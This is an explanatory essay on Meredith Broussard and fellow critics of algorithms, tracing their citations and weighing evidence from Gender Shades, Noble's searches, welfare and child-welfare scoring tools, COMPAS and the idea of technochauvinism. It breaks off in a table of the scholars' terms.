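# Meredith Broussard and Fellow Critics of Algorithms: O'Neil, Noble, Benjamin, Eubanks, Buolamwini and Gebru

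## The scholars, their main works, and who cites whom

Meredith Broussard is an American data journalist and an associate professor at New York University. She has written two books on what computers do badly, *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) and *More than a Glitch* (2023), and she coined the word "technochauvinism" for the assumption that technological solutions are better than others. Her work is part of a mostly American body of writing, most of it from the last ten years, about institutions that use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or a visit from the police. Cathy O'Neil, Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin, Virginia Eubanks, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru are also prominent authors in this field.

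Academics often call the field critical algorithm studies, meaning research on how automated systems reflect and affect power and inequality. Journalists have their own version, algorithmic accountability reporting, in which they investigate automated decisions and the people responsible for them. Broussard does both, so she is a convenient starting point.

An example from film streaming explains the vocabulary. Benjamin, in *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to her book *Race After Technology*, describes how Netflix can entice Black viewers with posters that show a film's Black supporting actors. The algorithm is the set of steps the computer follows to pick a poster, though in this literature the word usually means a system that scores, ranks or sorts people. To pick well, such a system needs training data, the past examples from which a computer makes a model. For a streaming service,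 these would be records of what people searched for and watched. The model is the mathematical pattern the computer extracts from those records and uses to predict which poster people will click. Benjamin points out that Netflix does not have to ask anyone's race, because viewing and search histories serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know. A badly chosen poster does little harm, but police forces use software with the same parts, and there the proxy may be arrests, which stand in for crimes committed.

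### The seven authors

Broussard started out as a programmer. In *Investigating AI*, her doctoral thesis at the University of Westminster, Broussard (2025) recounts studying computer science and English literature, working in the telecom industry on 1990s-era AI and then on internet technology, and quitting around 2000 to write features. About 2011 she discovered data journalism, which she defines as "finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories", and in 2013 she took one of the first tenure-track posts devoted to it. At her first interview for that job, a senior professor asked why she had no PhD. She answered that no American university offered one in the subject because there was nobody to teach it. She eventually earned a PhD with the thesis, which is a commentary on her two books. Anyone quoting it has to be careful, because it contains many pages of chapter summaries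 that she had Google's NotebookLM write in October 2024 so that she could criticize them.

Broussard builds software and then writes about building it. She wrote an AI program to find out whether Philadelphia's public schools had the books their students needed for the state tests. She adapted it from the "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. A second program, Bailiwick, helped reporters find stories in campaign finance data and held 94.2 million records by January 2017. She usually includes herself as a character in these pieces so that readers without technical training have somebody to follow.

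O'Neil's background is in mathematics. Jon Krohn, host of the SuperDataScience podcast, introduces her in the episode *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)* as a Harvard PhD and former Wall Street "quant" (someone who builds financial models). Her consulting firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), helps organizations check their algorithms for bias and other risks.

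Noble is an information scholar. The historian Mar Hicks, who reviewed Noble and Broussard together in American Scientist (2018) under the name Marie Hicks, describes Noble as a communications professor with a background in information science and sociology. Noble typed ordinary queries into Google and asked who profited from the results. Eubanks, a political scientist, studies the automated systems that public agencies use on poor people, and relies heavily on interviews with people who have dealt with those systems. Benjamin, a sociologist, brings together other people's experiments, news stories and court rulings in her book and analyzes them using science and technology studies and critical race studies.

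Buolamwini and Gebru are computer scientists. Their paper "Gender Shades" tested commercial face-analysis software without access to its code. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy organization, and Gebru later co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper on large language models.

### Publication order

| Year | Author | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | O'Neil | *Weapons of Math Destruction: How Big Data Increases Inequality and Threatens Democracy* |
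| 2018 | Eubanks | *Automating Inequality: How High-Tech Tools Profile, Police, and Punish the Poor* |
| 2018 | Noble | *Algorithms of Oppression: How Search Engines Reinforce Racism* |
| 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru | "Gender Shades: Intersectional Accuracy Disparities in Commercial Gender Classification" |
| 2018 | Broussard | *Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World* |
| 2019 | Benjamin | *Race After Technology: Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code* |
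| 2023 | Broussard | *More than a Glitch: Confronting Race, Gender, and Ability Bias in Tech* |
| 2023 | Buolamwini | *Unmasking AI: My Mission to Protect What Is Human in a World of Machines* |

O'Neil published before the others, so they could cite her but she could not cite them. Eubanks, Noble and Broussard must have been writing their 2018 books at much the same time, because publishers need months to turn a manuscript into a book and *Artificial Unintelligence* was on sale by April of that year. They could hardly have used one another's finished books, though they may well have known one another's articles and talks. Resemblances among the three books therefore probably come from shared sources and events.

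Benjamin's book is the first that could have drawn on all five earlier works. NetGalley, which supplies reviewers with advance copies, dates *More than a Glitch* to March 14, 2023, so the book could have drawn on everything except *Unmasking AI*, which followed later that year.

### Whom Broussard cites

The thesis lists O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* in its bibliography, and in it Broussard aligns herself with "journalists like Julia Angwin and Cathy O'Neil" who have shown that supposedly neutral algorithms infringe on people's freedoms. (Angwin led ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a criminal risk score. O'Neil is a journalist only in a loose sense.) In *How to Investigate an Algorithm* (2023), an essay adapted from *More than a Glitch*, Broussard goes further and calls O'Neil's book one of the catalysts for the algorithmic accountability movement. Broussard has also consulted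 for O'Neil's company, ORCAA, and helped it build Pilot, a platform that audits algorithms automatically and continuously, so her praise is well informed but not independent.

Broussard calls Benjamin's idea that technology discriminates by default "my own animating principle" as an auditor, because expecting discrimination makes it easier to see where a system might put some group at a disadvantage. She may also have drawn on Benjamin for the title of her second book, *More than a Glitch*. *Default Discrimination*, the second chapter of *Race After Technology* (Benjamin, 2019), opens with Google Maps directing a driver to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard" in Brooklyn because the software read the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. A page later, Benjamin writes, "This is more than a glitch." Her book came out four years before Broussard's, but in the essay Broussard credits her only with the idea and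 doesn't mention the phrase.

Buolamwini and Gebru found that face-analysis software works better on lighter skin and on men. Broussard uses this finding in the chapter on facial recognition in *More than a Glitch*, alongside the story of a Detroit man whom police arrested on a false match. Buolamwini and Gebru also measure a system's performance separately for different subgroups, such as darker-skinned women, instead of for everybody at once. Broussard recommends writing down a matrix of the people for whom an algorithm might fail, since this makes problems easier to spot. Broussard and Buolamwini also have an indirect working connection through ORCAA, which has carried out audits with Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

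In the thesis, Broussard names Noble, O'Neil and Benjamin as the inspiration for *More than a Glitch*. This is weaker evidence of Noble's influence than it looks, because the sentence follows the book's publicity almost word for word. The event notice in MIT Media Lab's *Meredith Broussard* (2023) places the book "in the vein of heavy hitters such as" the same three people, in the same order, then makes the same claim, that neutrality in tech is a myth. Authors often write or approve their own publicity, so Broussard may be sincere, but the sentence is still a poor guide to what she took from each of them.

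The essay is evidence that Broussard cites O'Neil and Benjamin, but it does not mention Noble. The thesis's bibliography lists neither Noble nor Benjamin. Broussard mentions both in the text and writes that critical race perspectives on technology inform her work, but she cites other people for those perspectives. The most direct evidence about the book is a reader's blog post, Kara.Reviews' *Review of More Than a Glitch*, which reports that Broussard cites Noble, Gebru, O'Neil and Benjamin. There is no particular reason to doubt this, though a list of names does not show how heavily she relies on any of them.

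Neither the thesis nor the essay names Eubanks. This is a little surprising, because the essay includes child protective services among the systems that auditors need to examine, and Eubanks had already written about them. It is unclear whether either of Broussard's books cites her. The thesis is a short commentary with a short bibliography, so it may leave out people the books cite. *Artificial Unintelligence* alone has fifteen pages of references, according to the ECU Libraries catalog.

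### Citations among the others, and their common sources

In her introduction, Benjamin also quotes O'Neil's remark that racism is "the most slovenly of predictive models". O'Neil is comparing prejudice to a bad algorithm that uses haphazard data.

Among the other six scholars' works, only *Race After Technology*, *Unmasking AI*, and whatever O'Neil, Noble, Eubanks and Gebru wrote after the spring of 2018 are late enough to cite Broussard. Whether any of them does is not established. The citations that can be traced are Broussard's citations of the others in her 2023 book, as one would expect from its date. This imbalance may only reflect which texts cite their sources openly.

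Broussard and Benjamin share some older sources. Broussard writes that all of the work on algorithmic accountability and disparate impact in policing "flows from" two investigations. (Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another.) The first is computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of online advertisements that associated Black names with arrest records. The second is the 2016 ProPublica investigation by Angwin and colleagues of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Benjamin draws on both, calling Sweeney's a "now classic study" in her introduction and quoting ProPublica's results in her second chapter.

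"All" is too strong. Sweeney studied advertising, and a Los Angeles group whose work both authors discuss, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, gathered its own evidence by interviewing residents about surveillance. Still, according to the remark, this part of the field began outside the group of seven. When Broussard and Benjamin agree about risk scores, they are also partly relying on the same ProPublica data, so their books should not count as two independent confirmations.

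### The film, the Center and the reviews

The documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) connects Broussard with Buolamwini and Gebru. It is about the "Gender Shades" project, and Broussard appears in it to discuss the people who launched AI and how their beliefs shaped the field, the theme of the sixth chapter of *Artificial Unintelligence*. Broussard writes in the thesis that audiences at her talks kept asking about that chapter and that she ended up discussing it in the film. She says her curiosity about why the idea had struck people led her further into the history of science and toward her next book, *More than a Glitch*.

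She also sits on the advisory board of the Center for Critical Race & Digital Studies, whose library includes *Artificial Unintelligence*, although that book is mainly about the limits of computing. Broussard made race, gender and disability her central subject only in the second book, which she describes as taking a more critical approach.

Reviewers grouped these authors early. In the 2018 review, Hicks paired Broussard with Noble and mentioned Eubanks's book as covering another facet of the same problem, when the three had had little chance to read one another. Hicks later became a source for Broussard, whose chapter on gender and databases uses an article by Hicks about a British civil servant who transitioned in 1958. When *More than a Glitch* came out, *Ms.* magazine wrote that Broussard "picks up on the threads of Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin", in a notice that Penguin Random House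 reprints. However, Sim (2024), in *Meredith Broussard, More Than a Glitch*, goes through the same book chapter by chapter for the *International Journal of Communication* and names none of the six. Notices like these are good evidence of how editors and readers grouped the books, but not of what Broussard had read.

### The spread of "technochauvinism"

Broussard's influence on other scholars is hard to trace through the six critics, but use of her word "technochauvinism" gives some indication of it. In her thesis, she reports that Google Scholar showed 375 publications that use the word. She submitted the thesis in April 2025, seven years after *Artificial Unintelligence* introduced the term, so the average is a little over fifty publications a year. That is enough to show that a fair number of other academics find the word useful.

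The count of 375 shows rather less about the idea. The search gives a passing mention the same weight as a whole chapter. It counts people who reject the concept along with people who use it, and Broussard's own articles along with everyone else's. It also combines different senses of the word, whose meaning began to broaden almost immediately. In the month the book was published, the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’* (2018) explained the term as blind optimism toward technology, which is broader than a belief that technological solutions are superior. The search misses misspellings of "technochauvinism", such as "technochauvism" in an *Information Research* review that praised the book's treatment of the concept. Without the same search for the terms that O'Neil, Noble and Benjamin coined, the count cannot show whether Broussard's has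 done better or worse than theirs.

Individual cases show more about how deeply others have used the concept. In 2022 Jennifer Cobbe wrote a report titled *Technochauvinism* for a research chair at Sciences Po, the French university, so at least one scholar has based a whole work on it. Broussard is also evidently pleased by a notice from @NYT_first_said, an automated account that posts each word the *New York Times* prints for the first time. But the notice came after one of the paper's reporters had interviewed her, so it may reflect little more than her own use of the word.

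## The argument they share, and the evidence for it

The seven scholars write about different kinds of software, but they give much the same account of how it comes to treat people unfairly. A criminal risk score is a good example. Police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, so they arrest people there more often for the same conduct. The score's designers want to predict crime but have records only of arrests, so they use arrests as a proxy. They also choose a target, the outcome the model will predict, such as a new arrest within two years. People from heavily policed places tend to get arrested again, so the model gives them high scores. A judge treats the score as a neutral measurement. The defendant cannot see how the company calculated it, so he has trouble challenging it. If the judge keeps him in jail, he may lose his job, which makes another arrest more likely, and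 that arrest becomes training data for the next model.

The result can be unfair even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Each step in the argument is a factual claim that may not be true of every system, so the argument depends on evidence about particular cases. The scholars also concentrate on different steps.

| Step | Who studies it most closely |
|---|---|
| Unequal conditions produce the data | Benjamin, through the history of racial discrimination |
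| Designers choose a proxy and a target | Noble, through a search company that lives on advertising |
| The model repeats the pattern | Buolamwini and Gebru, by measuring errors group by group |
| An institution treats the score as neutral | Broussard, through the beliefs of people who build and buy software |
| The people it harms cannot see or contest the score | Eubanks, through interviews with them |
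| The outcome becomes new data | O'Neil, through feedback loops in areas such as policing and lending |

The division is rough. O'Neil, for instance, has nearly as much to say about bad proxies as about feedback.

### "Gender Shades"

The clearest measurements in this literature come from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. For test images they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because skin tones differed widely between the African and the Nordic members. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the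 top three types as lighter and the bottom three as darker. These were the error rates in the spring of 2017, in percent:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall but misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Differences in photo quality might have explained this gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

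The study is less conclusive about the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that dark skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not described. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) was one of the later studies that investigated which features of a face matter. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) summarizes experiments in which skin type by itself had very little effect. The popular explanation, that the software cannot see dark skin, is therefore probably wrong.

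Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and the other two took about six months. Buolamwini and the computer scientist Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the guesses with a confidence score of at least 99%.

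Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original study, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that public embarrassment leads companies to improve their software, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs a year earlier, and the three original companies may have tuned their software to this particular kind of portrait.

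It is hard to say how a current system would do on the same test. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM has stopped making face-analysis software, Microsoft has decided to retire gender classification, and the League no longer gives out the test portraits because of European privacy law. The nearest recent equivalent is Elobaid's *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), which tested four general-purpose AI models from 2025 on photographs. Three of them identified people's sex correctly 94% to 99% of the time on two sets of images, with small differences between men and women. The fourth, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 95% on one set and 49% on the other, no better than chance. However, Elobaid reports results for sex and skin tone separately, so the averages could hide the kind of gap that Buolamwini and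 Gebru found.

Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, is a different task, and it matters more because police use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes rapid progress on good photographs but large remaining differences between demographic groups in false matches. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, the ten best systems wrongly matched two West Africans about 23 times as often as two Eastern Europeans.

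False matches are not always so rare that a ratio like this misleads, as it would if it compared one mistake in a billion with two. For West African women over 65, the best system in March 2025 made a false match in about one in 50 comparisons, against about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. However, according to the report, the chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company said that in practice the difference between racial groups is a factor of only about 1.5.

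Newer models that handle both images and text have a similar problem. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, a 2026 benchmark of face matching, tested eight of them. On one standard set of photographs, their accuracy varied more by ethnicity than by sex.

Agencies do not always use the best software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes a British test that found higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Human carelessness was a large factor in these arrests. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin based on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, without corroborating evidence, and he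 spent 17 months in jail.

### Noble's searches

Noble's best-known evidence is a Google search for "black girls" that she ran in September 2011, saving the first page of results. The top result was a pornographic site, and more appeared below it, although she had not used any sexual word. In *Algorithms of Oppression* she blames the commercial basis of search. Google earns its money from advertisers, and pornography companies put a lot of money and skill into ranking highly, whereas Black girls have no comparable influence over what appears in searches for them.

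Noble writes that by August 2012 pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", but searches for Latina and Asian girls still brought up sexualized pages. Google had changed its ranking algorithm by then. Noble had published a magazine article about the problem that year, but outsiders cannot tell whether her criticism influenced the change.

Her searches are good evidence that this happened, but not of how often such things happen. Google's results vary with the date, the place and the user, and a researcher is more likely to save a shocking page than a dull one. To estimate a rate, she would have needed to fix a long list of searches in advance, run them for several groups from many computers, and count the results. Latanya Sweeney's study of online advertisements came closer, with searches for more than two thousand names.

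When people complained about racist image results in 2016, Google answered that its results reflected content from across the web. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks an engineer caused them on purpose, but a weak one to Noble, who argues that a company must choose what its rankings reward and is responsible for that choice. The change in the results for "black girls" shows that Google could produce a different page.

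### Indiana and Allegheny County

Eubanks wrote about people who depended on the decisions. In 2006 Indiana signed a contract worth more than a billion dollars with a group of companies led by IBM to automate applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Call centers and scanned documents replaced caseworkers who knew the families. If a page went missing or an applicant missed a phone appointment, the state could close the case for "failure to cooperate".

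Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* that Indiana denied more than a million applications in the first three years of automation, 54% more than in the previous three. Omega Young lost her Medicaid after missing an appointment because she was in the hospital with cancer. She died the day before she won her appeal. The state canceled its contract with IBM in 2009, and the courts eventually ruled that IBM had breached it.

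The 54% increase was in the number of denials, not the denial rate. Applications rose during the recession that began at the end of 2007, so denials would probably have risen somewhat anyway. Indiana is also an odd example of algorithmic bias, because the computers mostly followed fixed rules and no model was trained on past data. It is much better evidence for the later part of the argument, because officials treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, and applicants often could not find out which document was missing.

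Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is a harder case for the critics, because officials there consulted the public and published much about their system. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has produced a score from 1 to 20 when somebody reports a family to the child-abuse hotline. Call screeners look at the score when they decide whether to send an investigator. Eubanks objects mainly to the tool's proxies for abuse. There were too few confirmed cases of severe abuse to build a model on, so the designers built one to predict whether someone would report the child again or the county would place the child in foster care. Both depend on the judgment of neighbors, teachers and officials, who may be quicker to suspect a poor or Black family. The tool's information also comes largely from public services, so it can include a parent's drug treatment through the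 county but not treatment the parent pays for at a private clinic.

The county published a reply to the book, saying that screeners and their supervisors make the decision, that the score summarizes records they could already look up, and that it plays no part in what an investigator concludes. The county later stopped predicting repeat reports, the weaker of the two proxies. There is also some evidence that screeners use their own judgment. When a software fault produced some wrong scores, they were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. This is a fair answer to the fear that a machine decides which families to investigate, but it leaves Eubanks's point about whose records the tool uses largely unanswered.

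The economists Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether children are better or worse off with a score, which interviews cannot show. Their paper *Better Together?*, last revised in February 2026, reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who also helped to develop Allegheny's tool, created the county's tool, which worked in a similar way. It predicted from a family's history whether the agency would remove the child within two years. Workers reviewing a report could see the score for about half of the households, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

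Grimon and Mills judged the tool by hospital records rather than by the agency's own decisions. Children whose reviewers had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. The p-value was 0.068, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. An earlier version of their paper had put the reduction at 29%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance but not the index itself, so the evidence is encouraging but somewhat fragile.

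The evidence on inequality is weaker still. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft had reported a highly significant result, which came from a software error. Grimon and Mills also found that workers without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while workers with it investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

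Surprisingly, workers with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than workers without it. Their notes suggest that seeing the family history as a single number left them more time to think about the new allegation. The trial therefore supports giving a score to experienced people who discuss each case, and Grimon and Mills estimate that relying on the score alone would have led to worse results. The result counts against the view that a tool like Allegheny's must hurt poor children. The trial is not a test of Allegheny itself, since the Colorado county was richer than the national average and 92% white.

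### COMPAS

The most famous dispute in the field is about the COMPAS reoffending score. Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score (47.7%, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants).

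Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was equally reliable for both races. About six in ten people with medium or high scores went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white. ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers, because reoffending rates in the data differed by race, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Suppose, for example, that two groups have 1,000 people each, and that 500 reoffend in the first and 200 in the second. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

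| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone with a flag | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 | 80 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag | 40% | 10% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. The first group has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there. Because 40% of flags are mistakes in both groups, more flags also mean more mistakes. Those mistakes are spread over only 500 people who would not have reoffended, compared with 800 in the second group.

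The general formula, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags a non-reoffender or never flags a reoffender. The designers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 10% while keeping v equal for both groups, but the score would then flag only 75 of that group's 500 reoffenders, or 15%, compared with 60% in the second group.

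The arithmetic shows that a better programmer could not have made all of these measures equal, and that unequal false alarms do not by themselves prove that a score is less reliable for Black defendants or that anybody built a racial penalty into it. It does not show that COMPAS was fair, because somebody still has to decide whether it is worse to jail a person who would have stayed out of trouble or to release one who commits another crime. That depends partly on what a high score leads to. A false alarm does a defendant far less harm if it leads to an offer of drug treatment than if it leads to six months in jail.

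The formula also takes the reoffending rates as given. COMPAS and ProPublica both had to rely on police and court records. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and the score may be less equally reliable for Black and white defendants than it looks. This is probably the critics' best point about COMPAS, and studying the scores alone cannot settle it.

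### Judging an algorithm by its effects

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about the accuracy of the scores, but neither showed how many people judges had jailed or released because of them. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks a system's effects on people matter most. In *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), he starts from the observation that algorithms regularly produce injustice even when data scientists mean well, and he proposes a broader step-by-step process for developing them. The title goes back to a 2020 paper he wrote with the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. They borrowed the idea from the legal realists, who wanted to know what laws did to people in practice and were impatient with judges who cared only about the logic of the rules.

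On this view, a mediocre score that officials use well can be better than a very accurate one they use badly. Randomized trials are a good way to test how a score works in practice. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another recent one in child welfare, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more of them went into foster care. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

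Whether this counts as a success depends partly on one's view of foster care, which can rescue a child from a dangerous home or break up a family that needed help with the rent. Reports of maltreatment may also fall simply because a child no longer lives with the parents people were reporting. The hospital records in Colorado are a better measure of harm to children, but they don't show how an investigation affects the parents, which is a large part of what Eubanks wrote about.

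## What technochauvinism means and how it differs from the other terms

Technochauvinism is the assumption that technological solutions are superior to others. It is a bias in the people who choose tools, such as a school official who buys tablets in the belief that they must be better than books. Broussard proposes using "the correct tool for the task" instead, which may be a computer or a book that a parent reads to a child.

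Broussard told the Los Angeles Times that a board book suits a toddler better than a computer does, because small children cannot control a mouse and the book never runs out of power. Her larger example was One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap laptops to children in poor countries. Many rural pupils had no electricity at home, so the designers added a hand crank. But teachers did not know how to fit the laptops into their lessons, and lesson plans in local languages were often missing. According to Broussard, people ended up using the laptops to watch movies, television and pornography. She still wants computers in schools, as "an add-on, not a substitute".

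Her wording varies in strength. In the same interview she described a belief that the technological solution is "always better than every other solution", which hardly anyone holds. Her examples fit a weaker version, in which people presume that the computer is the right choice and expect everyone else to prove that it isn't, as many sensible people do. Broussard does not presume that the computer is the wrong choice. In getAbstract's *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*, she says that the right tool is sometimes "absolutely a computer".

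### The Philadelphia textbooks

Broussard's most detailed example, which she recounts in *The Atlantic* (2014), began when her first-grade son had to list natural resources for homework. She suggested oil, gas and coal, but he objected that they were not on the teacher's list. He would start taking Pennsylvania's standardized tests in third grade, and she wondered how any child was supposed to work out the expected answers, so she set out to use data to beat the test.

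After six months, Broussard found that students could beat the standardized tests by reading the right textbook. The three companies behind most American standardized tests also published the books that prepared students for them. A 2009 question asked third graders to write a three-digit even number and explain how they got it. A child who gave a correct number but not the expected explanation received one point out of two. Most Philadelphia elementary schools used a curriculum that drilled pupils in that explanation, but a child without the book would have had to guess it.

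Broussard therefore asked whether the schools had the books, and what it would cost to buy the missing ones. The district did not know, and it had no list of which curriculum each school used. It did have a database in which schools were supposed to record their textbooks. She built a program, Stacked Up, that worked out each school's curriculum from those records and compared the number of books with the number of students.

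The average school had 27% of the books it needed, and at least ten schools had none on record. Buying the missing books would have cost $68 million. Tilden Middle School had 42 copies of its reading textbook for 117 eighth graders. A copy cost $114.75, while the school received $30.30 per student for books in all subjects that year and nothing the next.

Broussard visited a high school whose records showed no copies of a certain calculus book. She and a math teacher found 24 new copies in a box on the floor of a locked office. Philadelphia already had the computerized inventory that a technochauvinist might have recommended, but deep budget cuts had left too few staff to count the books and enter the numbers. The official responsible for supplies relied instead on checklists that principals emailed to him. Broussard concluded that the district's data problem was "actually a people problem".

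This is why Broussard recommended books and the money to pay for them, rather than more software. She also urged officials to stop using tests that depend on particular books, or at least to stop judging teachers by the scores until the books arrived. But she had used a computer to find the shortage, and she writes that keeping track of millions of books takes both technology and enough people.

The numbers are less reliable than the story, because the 27% comes from the same database that omitted the box of calculus books. Broussard thinks the $68 million figure was probably too low, but unrecorded books like those would make it too high.

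Broussard also did not show that books would raise scores. Tilden's eighth graders averaged 29.4% on the state reading test, compared with 57.9% across the district, but a school that lacks books usually lacks other things too. She warned, according to the Philadelphia Citizen, that the right textbooks would not magically raise the scores. In the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence* she is more confident, calling a book in a child's hands "quite effective".

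Trials of textbooks and laptops in other countries had discouraging results. When the economists Paul Glewwe, Michael Kremer and Sylvie Moulin gave textbooks to randomly chosen schools in Kenya, average scores did not rise, apparently because the books were too hard for most pupils. A randomized trial of One Laptop per Child in Peru found no gain in math or language. Textbooks might have helped more in Philadelphia, where the tests followed them closely, but nobody ran a trial there to find out.

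### Minsky, the communes and IBM

In the sixth chapter of *Artificial Unintelligence*, Broussard looks for the origins of technochauvinism. She focuses on Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and gives the counterculture of the 1960s an "enormous role". Young Americans had founded communes hoping to live beyond the reach of government. When the communes failed, she says, their supporters took the same hope to cyberspace. She traces both Silicon Valley's dislike of regulation and the internet's lack of national territories to this. A good example of the connection is Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people on communes, and later wrote a book about MIT's Media Lab, where Minsky taught.

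According to Heath (2021), in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, the chapter also attributes the belief to people treating a genius in one field as an expert in all of them. Broussard also describes a habit of "positive asymmetry", in which people in technology share praise and shun critics, so designers hear little about what might go wrong. This could sustain the belief in any company, even one whose founders had no interest in communes.

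A history like this can explain why a belief is popular, but it can't show whether the belief is wrong. It is also incomplete, since the US military paid for much of the early work on AI and computer networks. In *More than a Glitch*, Broussard adds a commercial origin. In a 2023 MIT Technology Review interview, *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI so much*, she discussed Charlton McIlwain's book *Black Software*, which describes how IBM wanted to sell new computers during the War on Poverty in the 1960s. The sellers looked for a problem to solve with their machines, but did not understand the problem they found.

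She also finds technochauvinism in the routines of police departments. In the 1990s and 2000s, many departments adopted CompStat, a system for collecting and analyzing crime statistics, and held weekly meetings about the figures. Broussard argues that these meetings taught police and bureaucrats to think of the numbers as objective, which made it easier to introduce predictive software later.

The police example shows how her subject changed between the two books. In 2018 she wrote mostly about technology that failed to do its job, such as the inventory that did not show where the books were, and in 2023 mostly about technology that reinforces inequality, often while working as designed. The title *More than a Glitch* distinguishes these later problems, which last until someone redesigns the system, from a passing fault that people can dismiss.

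One of her examples is the International Baccalaureate, which awards a high school diploma in many countries. In 2020 it canceled its exams and used an algorithm to assign grades, and some lower-income students lost college places or credit. In Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions?* (2023), she described a formula that helped decide who could get a kidney transplant. It included an adjustment for race that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. People expected these judgments to be objective because they were calculated. The same assumption had led people to waste money in the examples from her first book, and here it kept them from seeing discrimination.

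### The six terms

| Term | What it blames | Stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon of math destruction (O'Neil) | Opaque, damaging models | Use on a large scale | Audits and regulation |
| Technological redlining (Noble) | Companies that profit from discriminatory systems | Design of rankings and scores | Regulation and public alternatives |
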